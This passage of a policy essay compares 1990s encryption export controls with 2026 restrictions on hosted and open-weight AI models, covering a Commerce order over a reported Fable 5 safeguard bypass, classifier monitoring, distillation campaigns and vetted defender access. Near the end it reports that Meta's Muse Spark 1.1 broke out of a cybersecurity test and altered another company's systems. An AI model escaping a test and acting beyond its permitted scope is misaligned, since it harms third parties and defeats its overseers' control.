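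*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), from George Washington University, is the best-known count of encryption products made outside the United States. It updated the earlier survey and listed 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard. The total had grown by 149 since December 1997.

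Part of that growth may come from better searching. The researchers found most of the new products through web searches, at a time when more companies were putting their catalogs online. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers found five from a company founded in 1996, and some of these may have existed at the previous count. They updated only some of the older entries, so the total may also include products no longer on sale. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, an American software company.

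These problems don't affect the main finding much, because a foreign buyer needed only one good product. A more important limitation is that a list of products doesn't show how many people used them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The critics were right that strong encryption was available abroad, but officials could reasonably say that most foreigners would still end up with American software and weak keys.

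Officials weakened their case by making it hard to check. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that officials first denied that foreign encryption products existed and then, when studies found hundreds, called those products inferior. A briefing paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traced a later claim that American products were better to a classified survey of 28 products. Officials had blacked out the analysis of the foreign products in the survey's public copies.

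The German company Brokat is an example of how a restriction could help a foreign competitor. Founded in 1994, it offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. According to a report by advisers to the US government, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat won half of the European market for internet banking software within about four years. By then, encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because it had used its early advantage to sell banks other things. Baltimore Technologies sold software that sent the traffic of an American browser with weak encryption through the company's own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the browser and add the strong encryption that the rules had removed.

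### Lost sales and weak defaults

American companies said that the controls cost them a great deal of business, but nobody could work out how much. The National Research Council couldn't estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Security products alone sold for several hundred million dollars a year, while all the hardware and software that might include encryption sold for many tens of billions. Customers wanted Lotus Notes, for example, because it helped office workers collaborate, but they wouldn't have bought it without encryption. If a foreign company turned it down because the keys were too short, the loss could be counted as the value of the encryption or the price of the whole program.

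Some of the harm came from how officials ran the licensing system. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had described the approval as a formality. Other companies would criticize the system to the National Research Council only in confidence, because they feared officials would treat their next application less favorably. Their caution directly supports the worry that licensing gives a government leverage over its critics.

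The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Because American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, many didn't find it worthwhile to develop, sell and support two versions of a product. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but far more of them used the version on its website, which was easier to get but had to meet the export rules. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. Americans could replace it with stronger encryption, but the National Research Council expected that many wouldn't.

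Some suppliers removed more encryption than the export rules required. Kerberos is a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a computer network. The rules were lenient on such checks, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages, so most websites that distributed it took out all the encryption code, including the part that checked identities. One company removed every encryption feature from a product because it expected trouble with the rules.

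### The flaws found in 2015

To comply with the controls, programmers built a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into the standard software that secures web connections. That option had no legal purpose after 2000, but many website operators left it in place, partly for compatibility with older systems. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted the connection between a vulnerable browser and a website could make them use the weak option, then break the encryption and read or change the traffic. Another team announced a similar flaw, Logjam, in May.

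Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to see how many servers would accept the weak encryption that FREAK exploited, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam:

| Servers for secure websites | FREAK, March 3 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| All with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |

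The exposed sites included those of the NSA and the White House, and the FBI's page for tips from the public (Green, 2015, *Attack of the week*). Logjam also affected 14.8 percent of one common type of mail server.

These figures are shares of servers that were open to attack, and don't show that anyone attacked them. Later mistakes were also partly to blame. FREAK depended on bugs in browsers, Logjam depended on a design flaw in the security standard, and website operators had 15 years to turn the weak option off. But without the export rules, attackers would have had no weak option to select. Exposure to FREAK fell rapidly, which suggests that the weak option was easy to remove once people knew about the danger. A government that repeals a technical restriction should therefore also tell companies to remove whatever they built to comply with it.

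### How long the controls worked

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls but credit them with preventing the widespread use of encryption for 40 of their 50 years. In their account, the controls worked because American companies dominated the world market and wanted to sell one version of each product everywhere. Users also couldn't easily add security themselves, because it works best when programmers build it in from the start. The export rules had much the same effect as domestic restrictions on encryption, which the government had never seriously asked Congress to pass.

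Few private customers wanted encryption for most of the forty years, which makes that span less impressive. The controls faced a harder test in the 1990s, with mixed results. Between the 1992 deal and the 2000 rules, free programs such as PGP offered strong encryption, while most American software sold abroad had weak encryption or none. The controls may therefore have delayed strong encryption in ordinary software abroad by up to eight years.

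The true delay was probably shorter. Most Americans didn't use encryption either, though they were free to. The National Research Council concluded that low use abroad probably came from both the controls and a lack of interest in security. Diffie and Landau put political opposition third among their reasons, after the technical difficulty of adding encryption to communication systems and the weak market for it. Nobody compared similar countries with and without the controls, as Brown and colleagues did with American states and age checks, so the separate effect of the controls is unknown.

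The delay also did not affect some of the people the NSA most wanted to spy on. Major powers designed their own encryption, and the National Research Council described some of it as unbreakable for practical purposes. Smaller companies and poorer governments were more likely to depend on commercial products. But the NSA could benefit even when only harmless people gave up on encryption, because it had fewer encrypted messages to sort through. That benefit is specific to surveillance. If a harmless engineer in Beijing gives up on Claude, Anthropic learns nothing about what a dangerous user is doing, although it may have fewer disguised accounts to investigate.

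The amount of intelligence gained from the delay remains secret. Thirteen of the 16 experts on the National Research Council's panel had security clearances, so they could weigh at least some of the classified evidence. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

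Published AI weights are as easy to copy as PGP was. The National Research Council warned that a single program taken abroad could be copied without limit, and that the governments the United States most wanted to spy on were also the least likely to respect software copyright. The large size of AI weights now offers little protection. The compressed files for Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about a million floppy disks, but a company with a one-gigabit connection could download them in just over three hours.

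Foreign supply is also a problem for both kinds of control. It is worse for AI in that Kimi is a general-purpose model that can replace Claude for many jobs, whereas foreign encryption in 1996 mostly came as separate products that people had to find and install. But AI controls have an advantage because the best models keep improving. A sound foreign encryption program with 128-bit keys was as good as anyone needed, so the American lead disappeared once one existed. A foreign AI model that matches this spring's leader may be behind again by autumn. A control meant to preserve a lead could therefore keep working as long as American companies stay ahead, though Toner's objection still applies to one meant to keep a fixed ability out of reach.

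Leading AI models also cost more to develop than encryption software did. Zimmermann wrote PGP without a large company behind him, and the National Research Council thought foreign competitors were especially likely in software because developing it took relatively little capital. Training a leading AI model takes a huge amount of computing power, so a government has far fewer developers to regulate. This advantage lasts only until a developer publishes its model's weights, because people who copy them don't have to pay for the training.

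The encryption controls offer even less guidance on hosted models. A copy of PGP that had left the country worked without further help from an American company, whereas the developer of a hosted model can stop serving its users, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 order. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association, makes the same distinction, saying that the argument over encryption was about whether the technology could leave the country, while the one over hosted AI is about whether a government can have access withdrawn.

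Encryption is mainly a defensive technology. Denning's *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* lists uses such as protecting companies from espionage and keeping personal records private. Criminals use it too, and the Department of Commerce argued in 2001 that this made it harder for the police to uncover and prevent attacks. But encryption helps a bank robber mostly by hiding his plans, whereas an AI model could also help him break into the bank's computers, so denying him the model may directly prevent a theft. A rule that also keeps the model from the bank's security staff, who could use it to find flaws first, repeats the main mistake of the encryption controls.

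## Restricting access to hosted AI models

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department about its two newest models. By the end of the day, it had disabled both for every customer worldwide, including the Americans the order allowed to keep using them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. A report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order.

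Commerce acted by sending one company a letter, which it can use to tell an exporter that a particular item now needs a license. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it exported or transferred either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the shutdown was worldwide because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

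| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Everyone in supported countries | A small group of partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license | None | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" | None | Selected US organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the order | Everyone in supported countries, from July 1 | Vetted partners |

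The June 26 exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Bove (2026) put the partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

To get the order withdrawn, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company also promised the government early access to future models that matter for national security, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

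The order therefore changed what the supplier did, as Italy's block of ChatGPT had, and in less time. It also left almost no way to circumvent it, because the supplier switched the product off, as in TikTok's brief shutdown. It is less clear that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, and found that they could do what had alarmed officials. If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model that evening. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. Officials may also have worried more about what else the same bypass might make possible than about the one reported case.

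The drawbacks are easier to see. Every Fable 5 customer lost access to the model for more than two weeks. Some then found that it refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests.

### Whether using a model is an export

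Under American law, sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". When an engineer in Paris asks Anthropic's Fable 5 a question, she gets an answer but the model stays where it was, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported anything.

Commerce's earlier opinions suggest that giving someone remote access to Fable 5 isn't an export, because users never see its weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that letting someone use software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which remain on the department's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce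 explained that the mere possibility of access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because a foreign laboratory can collect enough of a model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover finished programs. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a conversation with a model a release of the model. The comparison only helps foreigners inside the United States, though, because sending a finished program abroad is an export. For the engineer in Paris, the better argument is that the model never left the United States.

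The order's breadth was another weakness. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order required a license for Canadians too. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person.

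Under a different theory, regulators would control a model's answers instead of the model. Under existing law, instructions for making a missile guidance system are controlled information whether an engineer or an AI model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. In response to straightforward questions, every model produced information that probably counts as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything from the information, so they couldn't confirm that it was accurate.

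Under this theory, the developer exports any controlled answer its model gives, and can owe civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into giving it. The advantage is that harmless conversations need no license. But deciding whether a technical document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Commerce's letter didn't use this theory, because it named the two models, not particular answers.

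Congress could settle much of the argument by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let Commerce require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and the department decides the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version the month before, and the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. On June 25, the lobbying group FDD Action was still urging senators to pass it, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

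Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims. FDD Action wants the bill mainly for another purpose, to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced chips they are barred from buying.

Commerce has since done much of that without the bill. In November 2026 it issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that requires companies to get a license before sending advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to firms with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of processing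 performance. That is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster for a large developer. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

A chip physically crosses a border, so Commerce doesn't have to argue that renting it out is an export. The rule targets companies that want to train or run their own models, so it does little about someone who wants to ask Claude a question. It also formally abolished the January 2025 requirement, never enforced by the government, that exporters get a license for some model weights.

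The only known lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption controls ended in much the same way. Commerce could therefore send another developer a similar letter, and that developer would have to obey it long before a judge decided whether it was lawful.

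### What a developer can learn about a user

A developer that wants to exclude some people from a hosted model has four kinds of information to work with.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where a connection appears to come from | Nationality, or where a VPN user really is |
| Payment | Who pays, and through which bank | Who uses the account |
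| Identity | A person's name and nationality, or a company's owners | Who uses the account later, or on whose behalf |
| Behavior | What someone does with the model | Who that person is, and often why they are doing it |

Location checks are inexpensive, and users don't have to fill in a form. They suit a rule about places, such as Anthropic's restriction on China, but they were nearly useless for an order about nationality. A location check can't distinguish a Canadian in Boston from an American in Boston, and it treats an American in Paris as a foreigner, although the order let her keep using the model.

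Payment details are more useful for identifying businesses than individuals. If a Chinese company's bank pays the bill, that is good evidence of who the customer is. But when a reseller pays, Anthropic can use the payment details to identify only the reseller, not his customers.

Given enough time, identity checks can answer the question in the June order. But the developer would have to ask hundreds of millions of users for passports, and many would leave. Most adults in the age-check experiment gave up rather than show an ID. People are probably less embarrassed to use a coding tool, so fewer would leave, but some of those who did would be customers the developer wants to keep.

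Governments can also make a license depend on such checks. A chip rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company that receives the chips to screen its customers and keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. This works better with a few hundred data centers than with millions of individual users. A data center operator that rents out thousands of chips has a contract and a sales manager for each large customer, so it can reasonably ask who owns that customer.

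Of the four, only behavior relates directly to harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study bypasses and shut down attacks. It says this policy is a real drawback for customers, some of whom don't want anyone to store their work.

Monitoring produces many false alarms because dangerous users are rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are dangerous, and a classifier flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous users and 9,999 harmless ones. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would lock out about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one.

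Anthropic reduces the harm that false alarms do to users. If the classifier flags a programmer's request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which is inconvenient, but she keeps her account. That lets Anthropic set the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some bypasses then only get users answers to the harmless requests inside the margin.

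The response to a bypass should depend on how serious it is. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the June bypass would have scored very low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same thing. A government could also use such a scale, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

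### Distillation and regional limits

Distillation starts with a large set of questions. A laboratory sends them to a strong model, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weaker model's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log *p*(answer | question)

Here *p* is the probability that the weaker model assigns to the strong model's answer. When *p* is small, the term for that question is large, and training raises *p*. The laboratory does not need the strong model's weights, but it does need its own computers and a reasonably good model to start from. The trained model may copy the strong model well on the questions in the set and poorly on others.

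Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 per account. A busy programmer could have that many exchanges in a month, so one such account might look ordinary. Anthropic would have had to compare accounts to notice that many of them were being used to ask related questions.

These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals this way, and they cover only the accounts it found. They don't show how much the three companies' models improved, which would be hard to measure even with the companies' cooperation.

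Making accounts harder to get and keep hinders distillation more than it hinders a single user. An engineer who wants help with her code needs only one account, so she can put up with a lot of trouble to get it, but a laboratory that wants 16 million exchanges has to go through that trouble thousands of times. If Anthropic had closed each account after half as many exchanges, the same campaign would have needed twice as many accounts, about 48,000. An attacker, by contrast, may need only a few answers and may get them before monitoring detects a pattern. A regional limit with persistent account closures could therefore slow distillation even while it fails to keep out most individuals.

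Regional limits also have a drawback here, because they push laboratories to hide their identities. If Anthropic sold openly to Chinese companies, it could watch the ten largest AI laboratories closely. But those laboratories could still buy extra accounts under other names, so Anthropic would have to keep looking for disguised customers. The open accounts would also let the laboratories collect more from its models.

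*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal by some members of Congress for federal guidance on how developers should defend themselves. One sponsor argued that American companies spend huge sums to stay ahead and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Guidance could help developers that have less experience with these attacks than Anthropic, but a laboratory in China would have no reason to follow it.

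### Access for vetted defenders

People who find and fix software vulnerabilities need many of the abilities that attackers want. Ordinary safeguards hinder their work because a defender's request to find a flaw looks much like an attacker's. Developers have therefore begun to offer their most capable cybersecurity models to organizations they trust.

Anthropic restricts access through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The project began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and government partners to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 followed in June on similar terms. This is a fairly pure form of tiered access, since the public and the partners use the same underlying model with different safeguards.

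OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.6 at the end of June, but only temporarily. It showed the models to the government before release. At the government's request, which DW also reported, it then gave them first to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and released the models more widely in July.

An organization qualified for Mythos 5 mainly by defending something important, and had to use the model for that purpose. Anthropic didn't set out detailed criteria in its June announcements. It also didn't say how many organizations it had turned away or whether any partner had misused the model, and without that information outsiders can't judge how well the vetting works. A program that had refused no one would deserve less confidence than one that had refused a third of its applicants. Similarly, one discovered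 case of misuse would be more informative than a statement that the partners are trustworthy.

Another problem is that the government helps choose the partners. When Commerce relaxed the June order, it started with American organizations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. A Dutch hospital may run the same software as an American one, but if only the American hospital's staff can use the best model to look for flaws, the Dutch hospital has to rely on others to share the results. Small organizations are also at a disadvantage. A volunteer who maintains a program used by thousands of companies may need Mythos 5 as much as Microsoft does, but he has no compliance department and no contacts in Washington.

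### Choosing among the three

Keeping a ban makes more sense for companies than for individuals, because companies need contracts and invoices that a developer can check. The June order was designed worse because it depended on a fact about each user that Anthropic couldn't establish.

How much harm a ban does by moving people away from monitoring depends on where they go. A customer who buys Claude from a reseller still has to get past Anthropic's classifiers, whereas someone who downloads a model can run it with no classifier at all. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse Claude, and that with no ban Anthropic's monitoring would stop 80 of them. A ban makes 30 give up, and the rest divide between resellers and downloaded models:

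| | To resellers | To downloads | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | – | – | 20 |
| Ban, few switch | 65 | 5 | 18 |
| Ban, many switch | 40 | 30 | 38 |

The monitoring stops four in five of the people who use resellers but none of those who switch to a downloaded model. The ban therefore slightly reduces misuse if people use resellers and nearly doubles it if they switch, although the same number give up in both cases. The example is somewhat unfair to the ban, because people whom monitoring stops could also switch to a downloaded model. Just Security similarly objects that if Chinese developers have no such limits, broad restrictions on what American models will answer lose American companies business without improving public security.

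*Licensing* suits a model such as Mythos 5, whose value to a defender comes from the same abilities that make it dangerous. The weakness of licensing is the power it gives officials, as in June, when Commerce acted through a confidential letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of its concern. The company said officials at first described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and still relied on federal contracts, and the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply-chain risk" in a separate dispute. Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could hinder the share sale. Anthropic may have made its commitments to the government because they were sensible, but it would have had strong reasons to make them even if they were not.

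Published criteria would help. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce identifies the technical features that concern it, the department could put them in a public control that applies to every developer. On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would also give the company some protection against another letter like this one.

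On June 30, Commerce dropped the nationality requirement for Fable 5, and Anthropic relied instead on safeguards that apply to everyone. An American thief is now subject to the same classifier as a foreign one, which is an improvement on an order that in principle didn't restrict Americans. But the safeguards will sometimes fail. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible, and it expects that somebody will eventually find a bypass that works across a wide range of attacks. Anthropic could then change the classifier or suspend the model, but it couldn't undo an attack that had already happened.

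For Fable 5, general access with strong safeguards looks better than a rule based on nationality. The restriction on China is harder to drop entirely, because that would let the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation buy access openly and in bulk. Anthropic could keep refusing Chinese-owned companies but license individual engineers who prove their identity. A monthly cap on each license wouldn't be enough to prevent distillation, since the accounts in Anthropic's accusation averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. The identity check would also have to stop one laboratory from collecting thousands of licenses in other people's names.

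## Restricting AI models whose weights are published

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the forerunner of K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. Between those dates, American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions. If they had persuaded Moonshot to withhold the weights, the company could still have withdrawn the model later. After July 27, nobody could shut down Kimi K3 the way Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 in June.

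### What a rule can still reach

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, thinks governments still have some options. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The file itself isn't one, because anyone who has a copy can make more. The plausible chokepoints are the organizations around the file:

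| Who | What a rule could demand | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Take the files down | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run the model, or check who uses it | Foreign clouds and people with their own hardware |
| Government purchasers | Stop buying products that use the model | Everyone else |
| Large firms | Stop using the model, or disclose that they do | Individuals and firms that hide it |
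| The developer | Test the next model, or get a license, before release | Models already published |

Which of these matters most depends partly on the model's size. Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, so a rule for cloud companies would affect most of its users. It would not stop anyone from running a model that fits on a laptop. Small models can be harmful too. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that people were making child sexual abuse images with models well below 10 billion parameters (individual weights), the size at which the US government began to treat a model as a possible security risk.

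Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the strongest case for enforcing restrictions through the companies that host models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes a general ban on open-weight models but supports banning any that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy compares the objection that only criminals would keep using a banned model to the one made against gun laws, and points out that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography knowing that some people will continue. Someone who wants a banned model would usually have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

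He is probably right about ordinary companies, which wouldn't build a product on a model they had to find on the dark web. His argument is less convincing for attackers, because they need to find the weights only once. Britain's larger rounds of piracy blocking worked by making people search for new sites, which is a repeated nuisance for someone who wants a new film every week.

Hosts of open-weight models also serve defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. It worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and none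 of its sensitive data left the company. A program for vetted defenders, such as Project Glasswing, might have given Hugging Face a model that would help, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the data to someone else.

### The rule that exempted published weights

The United States has tried once to control exports of model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a license to export the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That many operations would take nine and a half months on 10,000 chips that each did 400 trillion a second. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told the magazine Reason that every model then in existence fell below the threshold.

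The rule exempted published weights, however powerful the model, even though these spread most easily. Its purpose was narrower than limiting the spread of models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* quotes the government's aim of ensuring that the weights of the most advanced American models left the country "only under stringent security conditions". Suppose an American developer wanted to serve customers in the Middle East from a local data center. Someone who stole the weights there could run the model without the developer's safeguards and sell copies to others. A licensing officer could have required better security before the weights left the United States. The exemption didn't weaken this protection, because anyone can get published weights without stealing them.

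But the rule could protect only the capabilities that the best closed model had and the best published one lacked. A thief has no reason to break into a data center if Kimi, whose weights are published, can already do what he wants. Because published weights were exempt, a developer also needed a license to send its weights to a guarded building abroad but not to post them online for anyone to download. This probably wasn't a serious loophole, since few companies would give away an expensive model to avoid applying for a license. Still, the rule did nothing to keep terrorists from using open-weight models.

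Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

### Washington after Kimi K3

Before Kimi K3, officials in the Biden and Trump administrations had mostly left open-weight models unrestricted. In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting the open weights then available but wanted the government to keep the ability to impose restrictions later. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, went further and suggested that the United States should export its open-weight models, not restrict them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

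In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. The accusation was consistent with his defense of American exports in 2025, because it concerned how a foreign competitor had trained its model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". It isn't clear how much distillation helped Moonshot. Uren cites two skeptics, the researcher Nathan Lambert and Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball's doubts are notable because his employer would benefit from restrictions on Kimi.

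American companies need a license to supply anyone on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software for its next model, but it wouldn't stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3 for free. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the administration also considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That order would have affected Kimi K3 immediately. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models and Microsoft rents computers to them, so both had a commercial interest in the outcome.

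Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the more plausible case against Chinese open weights is about trade, and the White House now talks about them in similar terms. Whether a leaky rule would work depends partly on its aim. If officials want American businesses to pay for American models, a rule for cloud companies and large firms could achieve most of that, because those businesses want to obey the law. The same rule would do much less to keep a hacking tool from criminals. American developers may well have the trade aim in mind. Uren relays a claim by an Axios source close to the administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

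Congress has so far restricted only which models the government itself uses. The defense bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and Sharma says every other limit Congress has enacted also works through government purchasing. An agency has no reason to evade a rule about its own computers, but it may not know which models are in the products it buys. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

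Chinese AI models are much easier to replace than the Chinese telephone equipment to which some senators have compared them. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace equipment from companies such as Huawei in rural networks, then had to find another $3 billion, and six years later the work is unfinished. By contrast, Sharma thinks a foreign ministry using a Chinese model today could retrain on an American one within a few months. She expects this to get harder as engineers build more tools around Chinese models. For now, a government that waits to see whether a model is a problem doesn't risk a bill as large as the one for replacing the telephone equipment.

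The administration meanwhile started a voluntary safety review for powerful AI models, which MacCarthy says apparently excludes open-weight ones. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, broke out of a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would put that version outside the review. If anything, the review should be stricter for version 1.2, because Meta can fix or withdraw a hosted model when something goes wrong, but not the copies of published weights that others have downloaded.

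### Limits from Beijing

The Chinese government, unlike Washington, could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model. Sharma and Uren both mention reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of advanced Chinese models. Beijing has reasons to keep allowing releases, since Chinese companies publish weights partly to win acceptance abroad and the government presents AI as a benefit to all humankind. But the government also values control, and Uren doubts that it will be comfortable for long with letting anyone download a powerful hacking tool. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing supports open models, gives equal weight to security, and hasn't decided how to balance the two. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

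MacCarthy wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on narrow limits covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. He adds that the United States would have more bargaining power if it required every model, Chinese or American, to pass a safety test before anyone could sell it there. Moonshot earns money from customers who pay to use Kimi over the internet, so losing American customers would reduce its revenue, although it might earn enough elsewhere to accept the loss.

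By mid-November the United States hadn't punished any Chinese AI company over its models. It has instead tightened its rules on chips. The November rule on renting out computing power makes it harder for Moonshot to train a successor. According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule added license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials feared the chips would be diverted. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between making deals with China and firmly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, and predicts an outcome in between.

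### A proposal to name the users

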